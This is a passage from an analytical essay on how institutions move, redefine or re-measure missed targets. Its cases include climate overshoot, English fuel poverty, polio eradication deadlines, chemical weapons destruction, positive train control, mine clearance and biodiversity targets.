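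On the re-scoring test, the target is still missed, but the gap shrinks by 9 billion tonnes, or 36%, without anyone promising to emit less. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist who worked on the assessment, warned readers against taking comfort from this, writing that the gap had shrunk "because the benchmark has worsened" (Rogelj, 2026). Warming would peak at about 1.6 °C on the old path and at 1.7–1.8 °C on the new one.

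UNEP had little choice but to drop the old path, because it assumed that deep cuts would begin in 2020, and they didn't. JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026), by a group of European research funders, also treats the old paths as no longer attainable. UNEP's new benchmark allows for a hotter peak but requires faster cuts. Emissions must fall by an average of 5.7% a year between 2025 and 2035, compared with 5.0% a year under the benchmark that started in 2019.

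UNEP also differs from the railway in having no missed target of its own to defend. It published the old figure next to the new one, but governments, which do have a record to protect, are free to quote only the 16.

The new benchmark may not last long. It assumes that stringent cuts began in 2025, but the world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes that year, too close to the 2024 figure for UNEP to say whether emissions had fallen. To stay on the new path, the world must emit 45% less in 2035 than in 2025. Current pledges would deliver a cut of 11–15%. *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026), from IIASA, a research institute that supplied the scenario data, describes the effect of the newest pledges as negligible. UNEP warns that the lowest overshoot paths will become unachievable without stringent action, and that every five years of emissions at the current level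 raise peak warming by about 0.1 °C. Unless emissions start falling fast, the next revision will predictably loosen the benchmark, which means it is following performance even if there is a good reason for each change.

### What governments agreed in Antalya

The temperature goal belongs to the parties to the Paris Agreement, who had a chance to take a position on overshoot at their annual summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Under the UNFCCC draft of 19 November, they would have expressed "deep concern" that peak warming was projected to exceed 1.5 °C and reaffirmed their resolve to pursue 1.5 °C and to limit the size and length of any overshoot. They would also have held a high-level discussion of overshoot at their next session.

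No version of this text passed. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the final "Antalya pact" lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, and that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weaknesses. Neither account cites overshoot as the reason the pact failed.

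Governments also failed to agree on their programme for faster emissions cuts and on guidance about what national climate plans should contain, so they will take up both again at the next session. UNEP had told them a month earlier that the old reading of their goal was out of reach. They left Antalya without a joint declaration accepting the new reading or stating what each country would do about it.

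### The arithmetic of coming back down

To bring temperatures down again, people would have to remove more CO2 from the air than they emit. Warming rises roughly in proportion to all the CO2 that people have ever emitted, and the IPCC's best estimate is 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. If the same proportion holds in reverse, then undoing 0.1 °C requires

0.1 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 220 billion tonnes

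of net removal. At 10 billion tonnes a year, that takes 22 years. The world currently emits that much CO2 in between five and six years, so each year of delay at today's emissions takes about four years to reverse, even with a removal industry far larger than any that exists.

Returning to 1.5 °C from a peak of 1.75 °C would require removing about 560 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At a net rate of 10 billion tonnes a year, that would take 56 years. If warming peaked in 2050 and net removal began at that rate immediately, the world would get back to 1.5 °C in 2106.

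UNEP's estimate is lower, roughly 320 billion tonnes over the century. By the simple formula, removing that much would reverse only 0.14 °C of warming. Part of the difference arises because UNEP's peak of 1.7–1.8 °C is a level the world has a 66% chance of staying under, while its return to 1.5 °C has only about a 50% chance. The middle estimate of the peak is therefore lower, so the fall to 1.5 °C is smaller. Cuts in methane, which the formula leaves out, probably explain much of the rest. Methane breaks down within about a decade, so emitting less of it lowers temperatures.

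Other omissions make the task harder than the formula suggests:

- The IPCC's likely range for the warming from 1,000 billion tonnes is 0.27 to 0.63 °C, so reversing 0.1 °C could take anything from 160 to 370 billion tonnes.
- The 10 billion tonnes are *net*. If farms and factories still emit 5 billion tonnes a year, people have to remove 15 billion. They now remove about 2 billion, nearly all of it by planting and managing forests.
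- Oceans and land have absorbed about half of past CO2 emissions, and they release some of it again as the concentration in the air falls.
- Forests can burn, and some stored carbon can leak.

The formula also covers only temperature. Ice sheets that melt during an overshoot do not grow back as quickly as temperatures fall, and species that die out do not return. Two futures that both end the century at 1.5 °C can have quite different sea levels.

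### Honest planning or another delay

Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson would see overshoot as the latest example of an old pattern. In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (2020), they describe five successive ways of framing climate targets, each accompanied by hopes for particular technologies. Around 1992, governments spoke of stabilising the climate and counted on energy efficiency, nuclear power and forests. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set percentage cuts in emissions, and engineers offered to capture CO2 from power stations. By the Copenhagen summit of 2009, the focus was on the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air, and modellers had combined carbon capture with burning plant matter for energy. Targets were then framed as budgets for cumulative emissions and, in Paris, as limits on temperature, both of which left room for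 removing CO2 later.

On their account, each promise works the same way. Modellers include a technology that does not yet exist at scale and assume it will be cheap later, so their models include fewer cuts now. Governments adopt a target that is achievable in the models. The technology then arrives late or hardly at all, and emissions stay high. A new kind of target makes room for a new promise, and cuts can be delayed again without anyone intending it.

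The sequence that McLaren and Markusson describe is real, but some of the shifts in it also reflected what scientists had learned. Around 2009, climate scientists established that warming depends mainly on cumulative CO2, which made a carbon budget a better measure than a percentage cut in one year. Technologies also don't always disappoint. Renewable electricity capacity has grown three times faster than people expected when governments signed the Paris Agreement, according to IIASA.

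The case for planning an overshoot starts from past emissions. In *Temporary overshoot* (2023), Andy Reisinger and Oliver Geden treated a breach of 1.5 °C as almost certain and a return as possible but distant, and called for an open discussion of what a return would take. This is hard to call defeatist, given how small the remaining carbon budget is. Piers Forster and colleagues estimated in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* (2025) that, from the start of 2025, people could emit only about 130 billion tonnes of CO2 for an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C. That is around three years of emissions, and nearly two of those years have passed. A government that plans only for 1.5 °C will not prepare its coasts, crops and hospitals for 1.8 °C.

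In *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (2024), Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and colleagues accept that overshoot needs study but conclude that nobody can be confident temperatures will come back down within the expected time. They find that lowering temperatures would reduce long-term risks such as sea-level rise, compared with leaving them at their peak. But the climate may respond more strongly to emissions than the central estimates suggest, and guarding against that could take several hundred billion tonnes of extra carbon dioxide removal capacity. If they are right, an expected return to the temperature target is a poor guide for deciding today how high to build a sea wall.

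UNEP's new benchmark addresses part of McLaren and Markusson's complaint. Its modellers tied near-term growth in wind, solar and carbon storage to current trends and planned projects, and they limited how much land and storage a scenario could use. UNEP acknowledges that carbon removal on the necessary scale remains uncertain. In *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), Climate Analytics also complained that UNEP's September report said little about phasing out fossil fuels.

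The two sides disagree less about physics than about how governments will use the idea, which outsiders can observe. A government that took the return seriously would adopt the steeper near-term cuts and say how much CO2 it will remove, by when, and who will pay. Denmark has gone some way towards this with a goal of cutting emissions by 110% by 2050, which means removing more than it emits. Most governments have done neither. They have kept the target and barely changed their plans, which looks more like decoupling than a considered choice between the two readings.

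### Fuel poverty in England

The British government changed its definition of *fuel poverty* in 2013, a case with lower stakes and much better records. A household is in fuel poverty if it cannot afford to keep its home adequately warm. The old definition counted households that would have to spend more than 10% of their income on fuel to do so. A law passed in 2000 led to a target of ending fuel poverty in England, as far as reasonably practicable, by 2010 for vulnerable households and by 2016 for everyone.

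The number of households in fuel poverty in England fell from 5.1 million in 1996 to 1.2 million in 2004. Then energy prices rose, and by 2009 the number was back up to 4 million. The government missed the 2010 deadline and asked John Hills, a professor of social policy at the London School of Economics, to review the definition of fuel poverty.

In *Getting the measure of fuel poverty* (2012), Hills concluded that fuel poverty was a serious problem and that the 10% rule measured it badly. The count was so sensitive to energy prices that it made the government's record look better than it was when fuel was cheap and hid what its policies had achieved when fuel was expensive. The rule also included some well-off people with large, draughty houses. The 10% threshold was based on what poorer households had spent in 1988, and Hills saw no reason to keep it permanently.

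Hills proposed counting households with *low income and high costs*. Such a household would have to spend more than the median on fuel to keep its home warm, and that spending would push it below the official poverty line. The table applies both definitions to three invented households, assuming a median fuel cost of £1,200 and a poverty line of £10,000, and ignoring housing costs.

| Household | Income | Cost of a warm home | Share of income | Old definition | New definition |
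|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couple in a large old house | £32,000 | £3,300 | 10.3% | Fuel poor | Not fuel poor |
| Family in a draughty terrace | £11,500 | £1,700 | 14.8% | Fuel poor | Fuel poor |
| Pensioner in a small flat | £9,500 | £1,000 | 10.5% | Fuel poor | Not fuel poor |

The first row shows the problem Hills wanted to fix. The last row shows a drawback of the fix, since the pensioner is below the poverty line before paying for any heating but is no longer counted because the flat is cheap to heat.

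In 2011, England had 3.2 million fuel-poor households under the old definition and 2.4 million under the new one, a quarter fewer. The lower count made it easy to accuse ministers of defining the problem away, and the re-scoring test gives that accusation mixed support. Under either definition, the government had missed its 2010 deadline for ending fuel poverty. The new count stayed between about 2.4 and 3 million from 1996 onwards, so it erased most of the sharp rise after 2004. It also erased most of the celebrated fall before then, which a minister who only wanted to look good would have had reason to keep.

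Hills also recommended publishing the *fuel poverty gap*, the total amount by which fuel-poor households' costs exceed the threshold. He estimated it at £1.1 billion in 2009, about three quarters higher than in 2003. The government adopted this measure too, so the official statistics still reflected rising prices even though the number of fuel-poor households barely changed.

Less visibly, the new definition made the target almost impossible to meet, because half of all households have above-median fuel costs by definition and some of them will nearly always be poor. The argument for the new measure was sound, but it also helped the government drop its goal of ending fuel poverty by 2016. In 2014 the government replaced that goal with one of bringing as many fuel-poor homes as reasonably practicable up to a good energy-efficiency rating, band C, by 2030.

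The government changed the definition again in 2021, and this time the count went up. The count now includes any household that has a low income after housing and fuel costs and lives in a home with an energy rating below band C. On this measure, England had about 3.2 million fuel-poor households in 2019, compared with 2.4 million in 2018 on the previous one. The pensioner in the small flat counts again if the flat is rated below band C, but a low-income household in a home rated C or above does not, however much it pays for gas. When energy prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine, the official count hardly changed, and it was about 3.2 million in 2023. That year, according to government statistics, 8.9 million households would have had to spend more than 10% of their income after housing costs to keep warm.

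## Deadline extension: moving the date

When an institution moves only the date of a target, outsiders can measure the delay in years and, if it extends the deadline more than once, see whether the time remaining is shrinking. By contrast, the British government changed both the content and the date when it replaced its 2016 fuel poverty goal with one for 2030, so nobody can say how late the original goal is.

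### Measuring slippage

Suppose an institution sets a deadline T on date t and later, on date t′, moves it to T′. Its *slippage* is the number of years it has added, divided by the number of years since it last set the deadline:

s = (T′ − T) ÷ (t′ − t)

If the railway adopted its 2030 deadline in 2025 and moves it to 2035 when 2030 arrives, it has added five years in five years. Its slippage is 1, and the target is still five years away. If it had moved the deadline only to 2032, its slippage would be 0.4 and the target would be two years away. A slippage above 1 means that the target is further away than when the railway last set a date.

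Slippage can also be used to forecast roughly when an institution will reach its goal. If the institution waits for each deadline to expire and always extends with the same slippage, s, it will finish R ÷ (1 − s) years after it started, where R is the length of its first deadline in years. A ten-year goal with a slippage of 0.5 is extended by five years, then by two and a half, and so on, and takes twenty years in all. With a slippage of 1, every extension is another ten years, so the institution never reaches the goal.

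The slippage from a single extension can mislead, because an institution can keep it low by choosing an unrealistically early new date and may get a high value when it finally sets a realistic one. Dividing the total years added over several extensions by the total years elapsed is safer.

### Polio deadlines since 1988

Governments set the first deadline for ending polio in 1988, when the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting that directs the World Health Organization (WHO), passed the resolution *Global eradication of poliomyelitis by the year 2000*. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership led by WHO, UNICEF, Rotary International and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, has run the campaign since.

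Vaccinators first have to stop the wild poliovirus from spreading, and after several years without a case, a commission certifies that it has been eradicated. The table tracks the deadline for stopping the spread. WHO's *Global Polio Eradication Initiative Strategic Plan 2001–2005* (2000) extended it by two years, and the plan described in WHO's *Global Polio Eradication Initiative Progress 2003* (2004) extended it by two more. The later dates come from the plan that the Independent Monitoring Board (2011) was appointed to monitor, GPEI's *Polio Eradication and Endgame Strategic Plan* (2013), the 2022–2026 strategy as described in *The Last Mile in Polio Eradication*, and GPEI's board minutes (2025).

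| Deadline set | Wild virus to stop spreading by | Years away | Slippage since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1988 | End of 2000 | 12.6 | |
| September 2000 | End of 2002 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Late 2003 | End of 2004 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| June 2010 | End of 2012 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| April 2013 | End of 2014 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| June 2021 | End of 2023 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| September 2025 | About September 2026 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

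The table leaves out some revisions. In the interview *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, D. A. Henderson, who led the smallpox campaign, also counted an extension in 2007, and *So close* mentions a deadline missed in 2015. Adding them would split some rows without changing the totals.

The first extension of the polio eradication deadline looks harmless. By 1999 cases had fallen from an estimated 350,000 a year to 7,092 reported ones, and after twelve years of work WHO asked for two more. But between September 2000 and September 2025 the programme added almost 24 years to its deadline, a slippage of 0.95 years for each year that passed. Each deadline in the table was between one and two and a half years away when the programme set it.

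This pattern is hard to see in the individual values in the last column, because four of the six are well below 1. They are low because GPEI kept choosing early dates, often after good news. At the end of 2003 only six countries were still endemic, meaning the virus had never stopped circulating there, and WHO saw an unprecedented chance to finish within a year. But several states in northern Nigeria had suspended vaccination that August over fears about the vaccine's safety, and the virus was already spreading from there into eight countries that had been free of it. Afghanistan and Pakistan together reported three cases in the 15 months to April 2022, but 99 in 2024.

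An early date may also help to raise money. WHO's report on 2003 called for a "final push" and $130 million to fill a funding gap. Henderson rejected the belief that governments will pay for disease control only if they are promised eradication, calling it a weak excuse for failing to persuade them. He also observed that every extension up to 2010 came with a call for a more intensive effort, and that none had succeeded.

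The dates for certification have slipped in much the same way. In September 2000, WHO expected certification by the end of 2005. GPEI promised a polio-free world by 2018 in its *Polio Eradication and Endgame Strategic Plan 2013–2018*, and by 2026 in a later strategy. In July 2024, the programme's board moved certification to the end of 2027 for the wild virus and to the end of 2029 for type 2 variant poliovirus. Variant virus descends from the weakened virus in the oral vaccine, which can regain the ability to paralyse if it circulates for long enough among unvaccinated children. The 2000 plan covered only the wild virus, and the programme made its task harder by taking on the variant virus as well. For the wild virus alone, GPEI has added 22 years to the deadline in just under 24 years, a slippage of 0.92. Counting to 2029, it has added 24 years over the same period.

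GPEI's *Polio eradication strategy 2022-2026* (2024) explains the latest extension fairly candidly, separating problems within the programme's control, such as poor coordination across the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan, from those outside it, such as conflict. When GPEI announced the extension, it raised the budget from $4.8 billion to $6.9 billion, of which donors had yet to pledge $2.4 billion.

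Even so, the date for the wild virus already looks doubtful. WHO's 2000 plan described a certification standard of at least three years without cases. When Dawn published *Global polio watchdog calls for 'fresh thinking' and 'country ownership'*, Pakistan had reported 26 cases in 2025, which rules out certification before 2028 under that standard. Yet WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, from October 2025, still gave 2027. The commission could meet that date only by accepting a shorter wait. A shorter wait may be justified, since laboratories now look for the virus in sewage as well as in paralysed children, but it would mean redefining the goal as well as moving the deadline.

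### What the Independent Monitoring Board added

The polio programme had milestones long before 2010. The 2000 plan called for at most 20 endemic countries at the end of that year, at most ten at the end of 2001 and none by the end of 2002. But the organisations running the campaign largely judged their own progress, and a missed milestone led to another plan.

In 2010 the World Health Assembly asked for an Independent Monitoring Board, a small group of public health experts, to follow the programme's plan for 2010–2012. According to GPEI's *First set of global data published on milestones of Strategic Plan 2010-2012*, the board would rate each milestone as on track, at risk or missed. One milestone listed by PAHO (2011), the WHO office for the Americas, was that a country with a new outbreak had to stop it within six months of confirmation. Carol Campbell reported for SciDev.Net that the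 board aimed to hold individual countries accountable, which the collective reviews of the biodiversity treaty cannot do.

The Independent Monitoring Board writes its reports without showing drafts to the polio eradication programme, and it has predicted failure before deadlines arrived. In October 2011 it said that the world was not on track and that failure would be the most expensive in the history of public health, according to *The path towards polio eradication over 40 years*. The World Health Assembly responded the following May by declaring polio eradication an emergency and asking for a new plan. In its *November 2012 report* (2012), the board called the end-2012 goal "certain to fail", although it acknowledged that cases had halved in a year. In September 2023 it again warned that the programme would miss its deadlines for both the wild and the variant virus, three months before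 the programme missed them.

It is harder to tell whether the board also brought eradication closer. Wild polio cases fell from 1,352 in 2010 to 74 in 2015, and the emergency declaration probably helped. But India's last case occurred in January 2011, weeks after the board's first meeting, so the board's scrutiny played no part in the largest success of those years.

The Independent Monitoring Board's *The Glass Mountain* (2025) illustrates the limits of the board's power. In July 2025 its members questioned the director of Afghanistan's emergency operations centre about the south of the country, where vaccinators are not allowed to go from house to house. The director replied that the government would not permit it, and that employing women as vaccinators there would have "negative consequences". The board could publish its opinion of this explanation, but it had no means of changing the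 policy, and carrying out a threat to withdraw money would have harmed mainly children.

### American chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997 and gave countries ten years to destroy their chemical weapons. The United States had declared roughly 28,000 tonnes of nerve and mustard agents. Its army had already missed a 1994 deadline, set by a 1985 American law, to destroy most of the stock.

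The treaty set interim deadlines as well as a final one. A country had to destroy 1% of its most dangerous weapons within three years, 20% within five and 45% within seven, while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified the destruction on site. The United States reached 20% early but needed extra time to reach 45%.

A country that expected to miss the ten-year deadline had to apply a year in advance, with its reasons and a detailed plan. The organisation's Executive Council of 41 member states examined the request and could attach conditions, and the full membership decided. The treaty capped any extension at five years. In December 2006 the members gave the United States until 29 April 2012, the latest date the treaty allowed, and required a progress report every 90 days.

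Hardly anyone expected the United States to meet the 2012 deadline. American officials had said publicly in April 2006 that they expected to have destroyed only about two thirds of the stock by then. The cap was meant to prevent endless extensions, but it forced the United States to request a deadline it already expected to miss.

The army had destroyed about 90% of its chemical weapons by early 2012. The rest were in Colorado and Kentucky, where many residents opposed burning them and Congress had ordered a search for other methods. The army had to design and build two plants to neutralise the chemicals instead, and neither was ready.

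The members could not lawfully extend the deadline again, but they could have treated a miss as a violation and restricted the country's rights under the treaty. Instead, in December 2011 they voted 101 to one, with Iran against, to require any country that missed the final deadline to submit a plan with a completion date, keep reporting on its progress and receive visits from the Executive Council. They attached no penalty. The United States named September 2023 as its completion date and destroyed its last declared weapon on 7 July 2023.

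Slippage was 0.5 at the first extension, when the members added five years after nearly ten had passed. In 2012 the United States added more than eleven years after a little over five, for a slippage of 2.1. That is higher than any value in the polio table, because the previous deadline had been fictitious and the new one allowed for plants the army had not yet finished. The United States met the new date, so high slippage alone does not prove bad faith.

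### Positive train control

In September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, a district of Los Angeles, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages. Within weeks Congress required railways to install *positive train control* on most main lines that carried passengers or the most poisonous chemicals. The system tracks each train by radio and brakes it automatically if the driver ignores a signal or takes a curve too fast. The deadline was the end of 2015.

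Most railways were far from ready in 2015. They had to develop equipment that would work on one another's lines, obtain radio frequencies and put up thousands of antennas. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, could fine them from January 2016. The railways warned that they would stop carrying passengers and dangerous chemicals rather than run trains illegally. Because enforcing the law might have shut down much of the network, Congress extended the deadline two months before it took effect.

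However, the extension it passed in October 2015 was stricter than the original law in several ways. Railways got three more years, until the end of 2018. They could then get up to two more, but only if they had met these conditions by that date:

- They had installed all the equipment and acquired all the radio frequencies they needed.
- They had trained the employees who would use the system.
- The largest freight railways and Amtrak, the national passenger company, were running the system, or testing it with ordinary trains, on most of the lines that required it. Smaller railways had to have at least begun such tests or met a comparable standard.
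- They had given the regulator a schedule for completing the rest.

Each railway had to publish its own plan with yearly totals for equipment, frequencies and training, and report on them every year. The regulator also asked for quarterly figures and could fine a railway that fell behind its plan. A fine for missing one year's total was a much more believable threat than a shutdown.

Only four railways had finished by the end of 2018, and nearly all the others qualified for more time. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the regulator announced that the system was operating on all of the nearly 58,000 route miles that required it. Congress had originally allowed seven years and then added five, a slippage of 0.7 times the original period. It never had to extend the deadline again.

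People still died because of the delay. In December 2017 an Amtrak train entered a curve in DuPont, Washington, at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing three passengers. Investigators found that positive train control would have prevented the derailment. Under the original deadline, the system should have been working there two years earlier.

### Asking for more time under the Mine Ban Treaty

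The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty has the most elaborate procedure for extensions. Article 5 gives each country ten years from the day it joins to clear all the anti-personnel mines in territory under its control. A country that will not manage this can ask for up to ten more years, and can then ask again. Under the treaty and the working methods that its members have added, a request goes through these steps:

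1. About nine months before the members' next meeting, the country submits its request. It gives the length of the extension, the work done so far, the money and equipment available, and the reasons for the delay. It must also describe how the remaining mines affect people, the economy and the environment.
2. A committee of a few member states studies the request, consults specialists such as the International Committee of the Red Cross and sends the country questions.
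3. The country answers and can revise the request, for instance by asking for less time or adding yearly targets for clearance.
4. The committee sends all members its analysis, with a draft decision.
5. The members decide at their meeting. A majority is enough, but they nearly always agree without a vote.
6. The country reports every year on what it has cleared, and often has to supply an updated plan partway through. If it applies again, it must account for what it did with the previous extension.

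The procedure meets almost all of Bovens's definition of accountability, but a country that requests an extension is unlikely to face consequences. Members very rarely, if ever, refuse a request, because refusal would put the country in breach of the treaty without clearing any mines. They can instead grant a shorter extension, which obliges the country to come back soon with better information.

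Countries often ask for more than one extension. Fifteen received extensions in 2008, the first year members considered any, and twelve of them later asked for at least one more. Only Jordan, Nicaragua and Venezuela finished clearing their mines without asking again. At least six of the fifteen have now finished, including Mozambique, once one of the most heavily mined countries in the world.

A country's first extension request can be a poor predictor of the outcome, as Britain's was. In 2008, Britain asked for the full ten years, though it had not begun clearing mines from the Falkland Islands under the treaty, and critics saw the request as a plan to do nothing. Britain's slippage was 1.0. Clearance started in 2009. Britain asked for another five years in 2018 and finished in November 2020, more than three years before the new deadline.

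Zimbabwe took the opposite course. Its first three extensions lasted about two years each, because it did not yet know how much land was mined and needed time for surveys. Its slippage over those years was also about 1, then rose above 2 when the country received three more years in 2014 and eight in 2017. The ratio is the same whether a deadline is extended while surveyors are finding out the size of the task or while nobody is working, so an outsider has to check the area surveyed and cleared each year to tell which is happening.

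### Conditions, outside review and the nature of the task

The four cases give less support than one might expect to the idea that conditions and outside review distinguish productive extensions from endless ones.

| Goal | Interim conditions | Outside review | Penalty | Progress at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio eradication | Milestones since 2000 | Independent board since 2010 | None | Cases down by more than 99% in 2010 | Not yet certified |
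| US chemical weapons | Set percentages, then an agreed plan | Inspectors and member states | None applied | 90% destroyed in 2012 | Finished in 2023 |
| Positive train control | Equipment, frequencies, training, share of lines | Federal regulator | Fines | Working on about a tenth of freight routes in 2016 | Finished in 2020 |
| Mine clearance (15 countries extended in 2008) | Yearly plans | Committee of member states | None in practice | Varied | At least six finished |

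Polio is the hardest case for the idea that milestones and outside scrutiny help a programme meet an extended deadline. The polio programme has had milestones for a quarter of a century and an unusually blunt outside examiner for most of that time, yet its deadline has been repeatedly postponed. Penalties do not explain why some programmes finish and others don't either, since the United States faced none after missing its 2012 deadline for destroying its chemical weapons and still finished the job.

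The American army and the railways had goals that were easier to finish than polio eradication, though not because they were closer to completion when their deadlines moved. The polio programme had eliminated a larger share of its problem than the army had in 2012, and the railways had most of their work ahead of them. But a destroyed shell stays destroyed and an antenna stays up, so each year's work brings the end nearer. Polio can return to places that vaccinators have cleared, as it did in 2024, when the virus reinfected the parts of Pakistan where it had historically persisted. The army and the railways also controlled most of their remaining work, while GPEI depends on governments and armed groups that can keep its vaccinators out.

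The Mine Ban Treaty allows a rough test of this, because all fifteen countries went through the same kind of review. Britain, Denmark, Jordan, Nicaragua and Venezuela were at peace, had fairly well-defined minefields, and finished clearing them. Yemen has been at war for much of the period, with fighters laying new mines, and has received repeated extensions. The difficulty of the task and the country's control over it account for much of the difference, but not all of it, since Bosnia has been at peace since 1995 and is still clearing mines.

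The best evidence that conditions matter comes from the railways, where the rules changed while the task stayed the same. Most railways fell far behind under a single distant deadline, but they finished in five years once they had yearly commitments backed by fines. Some of that speed came from work they had done before 2015, such as developing the equipment, so the new rules explain only part of it. Still, the largest railways had a strong reason to get the system running on most of their lines by 2018, because otherwise they would have lost the last two of those five years.

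If that is right, conditions help most where an institution controls the remaining work and might otherwise put it off. An AI company that postpones a security goal, as Anthropic has done, is in roughly that position, except that it does not need anyone's permission to take more time. Conditions cannot remove an obstacle such as a war or a hostile government. Outside review still helps in those cases, because the Independent Monitoring Board let donors and parents know before the 2012 and 2023 deadlines that the programme was going to miss them.

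## Indicator substitution: measuring something else

A case of polio meant the same thing in 2024 as in 1988, so anyone could see how late the eradication programme was running. Outsiders can't make that comparison when an institution judges its progress by a different measure from the one in its target. The new measure may be better, because many targets use poor measures, so outsiders need to know what kind of substitute the institution has chosen.

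### Three kinds of substitute

If the railway wants to stop judging itself by deaths at level crossings, it could adopt a *better proxy*, a measure that gives more reliable information about the same harm. If nine people die in an average year, chance typically moves the total by about three either way, so the company would need years to confirm that it had cut the danger by a fifth. Suppose it also records 300 near misses a year, in which a driver clears the crossing just ahead of a train. Chance typically moves that total by about 17, so a fall of a fifth, or 60, would stand out after one year. Near misses are a better proxy only if they rise and fall with deaths, which the company can show by publishing both for several years.

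The company could instead *promote whichever sub-measure is improving*. If its safety report has always listed deaths, injuries and damaged vehicles, and only damaged vehicles have fallen, it can put that number on the cover. Every figure is still true, and as the experiments on flattering measures suggest, the managers may sincerely believe they have picked the most important one.

Finally, the company could *replace an outcome with an activity*, for instance by counting the crossings that have barriers. That count can rise every year, but barriers save few lives if the company fits them on quiet farm tracks and leaves the dangerous crossings until last.

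### From one biodiversity target to twenty

In 2002 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) promised to significantly reduce the rate of biodiversity loss by 2010. This was an outcome target, but it included no threshold for a significant reduction and no method for measuring the loss.

In *Global Biodiversity: Indicators of Recent Declines* (2010), Stuart Butchart and colleagues compiled 31 indicators to judge the result. Most measures of the state of nature, such as animal population size and habitat extent, were still getting worse, with no sign of a slowdown. Pressures such as nitrogen pollution were growing. Measures of government action, including the area protected, were mostly rising. Governments had therefore failed to achieve the outcome they had promised, but could still report success by citing their activities.

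Governments replaced the single target with the twenty Aichi targets for 2020. Some were outcomes, such as preventing the extinction of known threatened species, and others were activities, such as adopting a national plan. The new targets were more precise than the old one and therefore harder to evade, but having twenty of them also gave governments many more chances to report progress.

Reviewers scored the twenty targets by dividing them into 60 elements. The CBD's *Global Biodiversity Outlook 5* (2020) counted a target as achieved only if governments had achieved every element, and as "partially achieved" if they had achieved at least one. It reported that governments had achieved seven elements, made progress on 38, and made no progress or gone backwards on 13. The reviewers could not assess the other two. Someone could therefore accurately report that governments had achieved seven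 of the 60 elements, or that they had achieved or made progress on 45.

| Summary of the same results | Score |
|---|---|
| Targets fully achieved | 0 of 20 |
| Elements achieved | 7 of 60 (12%) |
| Targets at least partially achieved | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Elements achieved or showing progress | 45 of 60 (75%) |

The six partially achieved targets covered invasive species, protected areas, a treaty on sharing the benefits of genetic resources, national plans, scientific knowledge and funding. All six deal mainly with what governments do. Governments missed the target on extinctions outright.

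### The 2026 scorecard

The review at Yerevan in October 2026 scored the 23 Kunming-Montreal targets by a different method, so comparing its scores with those from 2020 can't show whether governments are doing better. The CBD's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (2026) explains that each target gets a score between 0 and 1. Half of the score comes from indicators, such as the area protected. The other half depends on how governments rate their progress towards their own national targets, and on how much of the global target those national targets cover. The table gives four of the results.

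| Global target | National targets on track, by governments' own assessment | Progress on indicators | Countries reporting numerical data | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Conserve 30% of land and sea | 50% | 25% | 65% | 0.38 |
| 4. Halt extinctions | 36% | 0% | 68% | 0.25 |
| 8. Limit the effects of climate change on nature | 43% | 50% | 18% | 0.75 |
| 14. Consider nature in all government policy | 38% | 50% | 12% | 0.25 |

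The target on extinctions scored 0.25 overall, despite scoring zero on its indicators. The whole 0.25 comes from the other half of the score, which is based on governments' plans and their opinion of their own progress. The target on government policy has the same overall score, although the world is halfway to success on its indicators. The Red List Index, which tracks how close species are to extinction, has kept falling since 2020.

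Press coverage of the draft used the same scores. Dunne, Dwyer and Chandrasekhar (2026), in *World falling short on 22 of 23 nature targets for 2030*, counted a target as falling short if the reviewers had not coloured it green. Only the climate target was green, and its score of 0.75 is on the boundary with yellow. Its indicators contributed 0.25, so the other half of the formula must have contributed its maximum of 0.5, even though governments rated fewer than half of their relevant national targets as on track.

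Governments also report on national targets that may be lower than the global one. The CBD's *Draft global report on collective progress* (2026) estimated that governments would be conserving about 23% of the world's land by 2030 if they all kept their present commitments. Every country could therefore be on track for its own target while the world missed the 30% target.

Some governments choose the easier part of a target. Target 18 calls for expanding incentives that help nature and cutting harmful subsidies by at least $500 billion a year. Dunne and colleagues reported that almost 60% of countries mention expanding helpful incentives in their national targets, but only 27% address the $500 billion cut and 5% set a figure for reducing their own subsidies. A country that leaves out the cut can report more incentives each year without reducing its harmful subsidies.

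The share of governments with national targets in line with the global ones has risen since the Aichi period, from about half in 2020 to 82% by the 2026 review. The reviewers warned that it was too early to detect any effect on biodiversity. *A Critical Year for Nature* (2026), a paper by biodiversity researchers, criticised the review's reliance on governments' own reports and called for an independent body to track actual efforts and outcomes.

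Governments responded at Yerevan with a set of priorities called the Yerevan Pathway, which covers harmful subsidies and support for developing countries. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), progress will be judged by policy changes and money delivered as well as by measurable improvements for nature. The CBD's *Global review of collective progress* explains that the second global review will take place two conferences later. On the usual two-year cycle that means 2030, when governments will have no time left to act on its findings.

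### How coverage became the headline

Target 3, known as "30 by 30", is the most famous of the 23 targets. By 2030, at least 30% of the world's land and sea should be "effectively conserved and managed" through systems of areas that are ecologically representative, well connected and equitably governed. *Representative* means the system includes enough of every type of ecosystem, and *connected* means animals and plants can move between its parts. Meeting the target therefore takes much more than protecting enough area. Protected Planet (2024), the official database of such areas, also emphasizes that the target "goes well beyond coverage".

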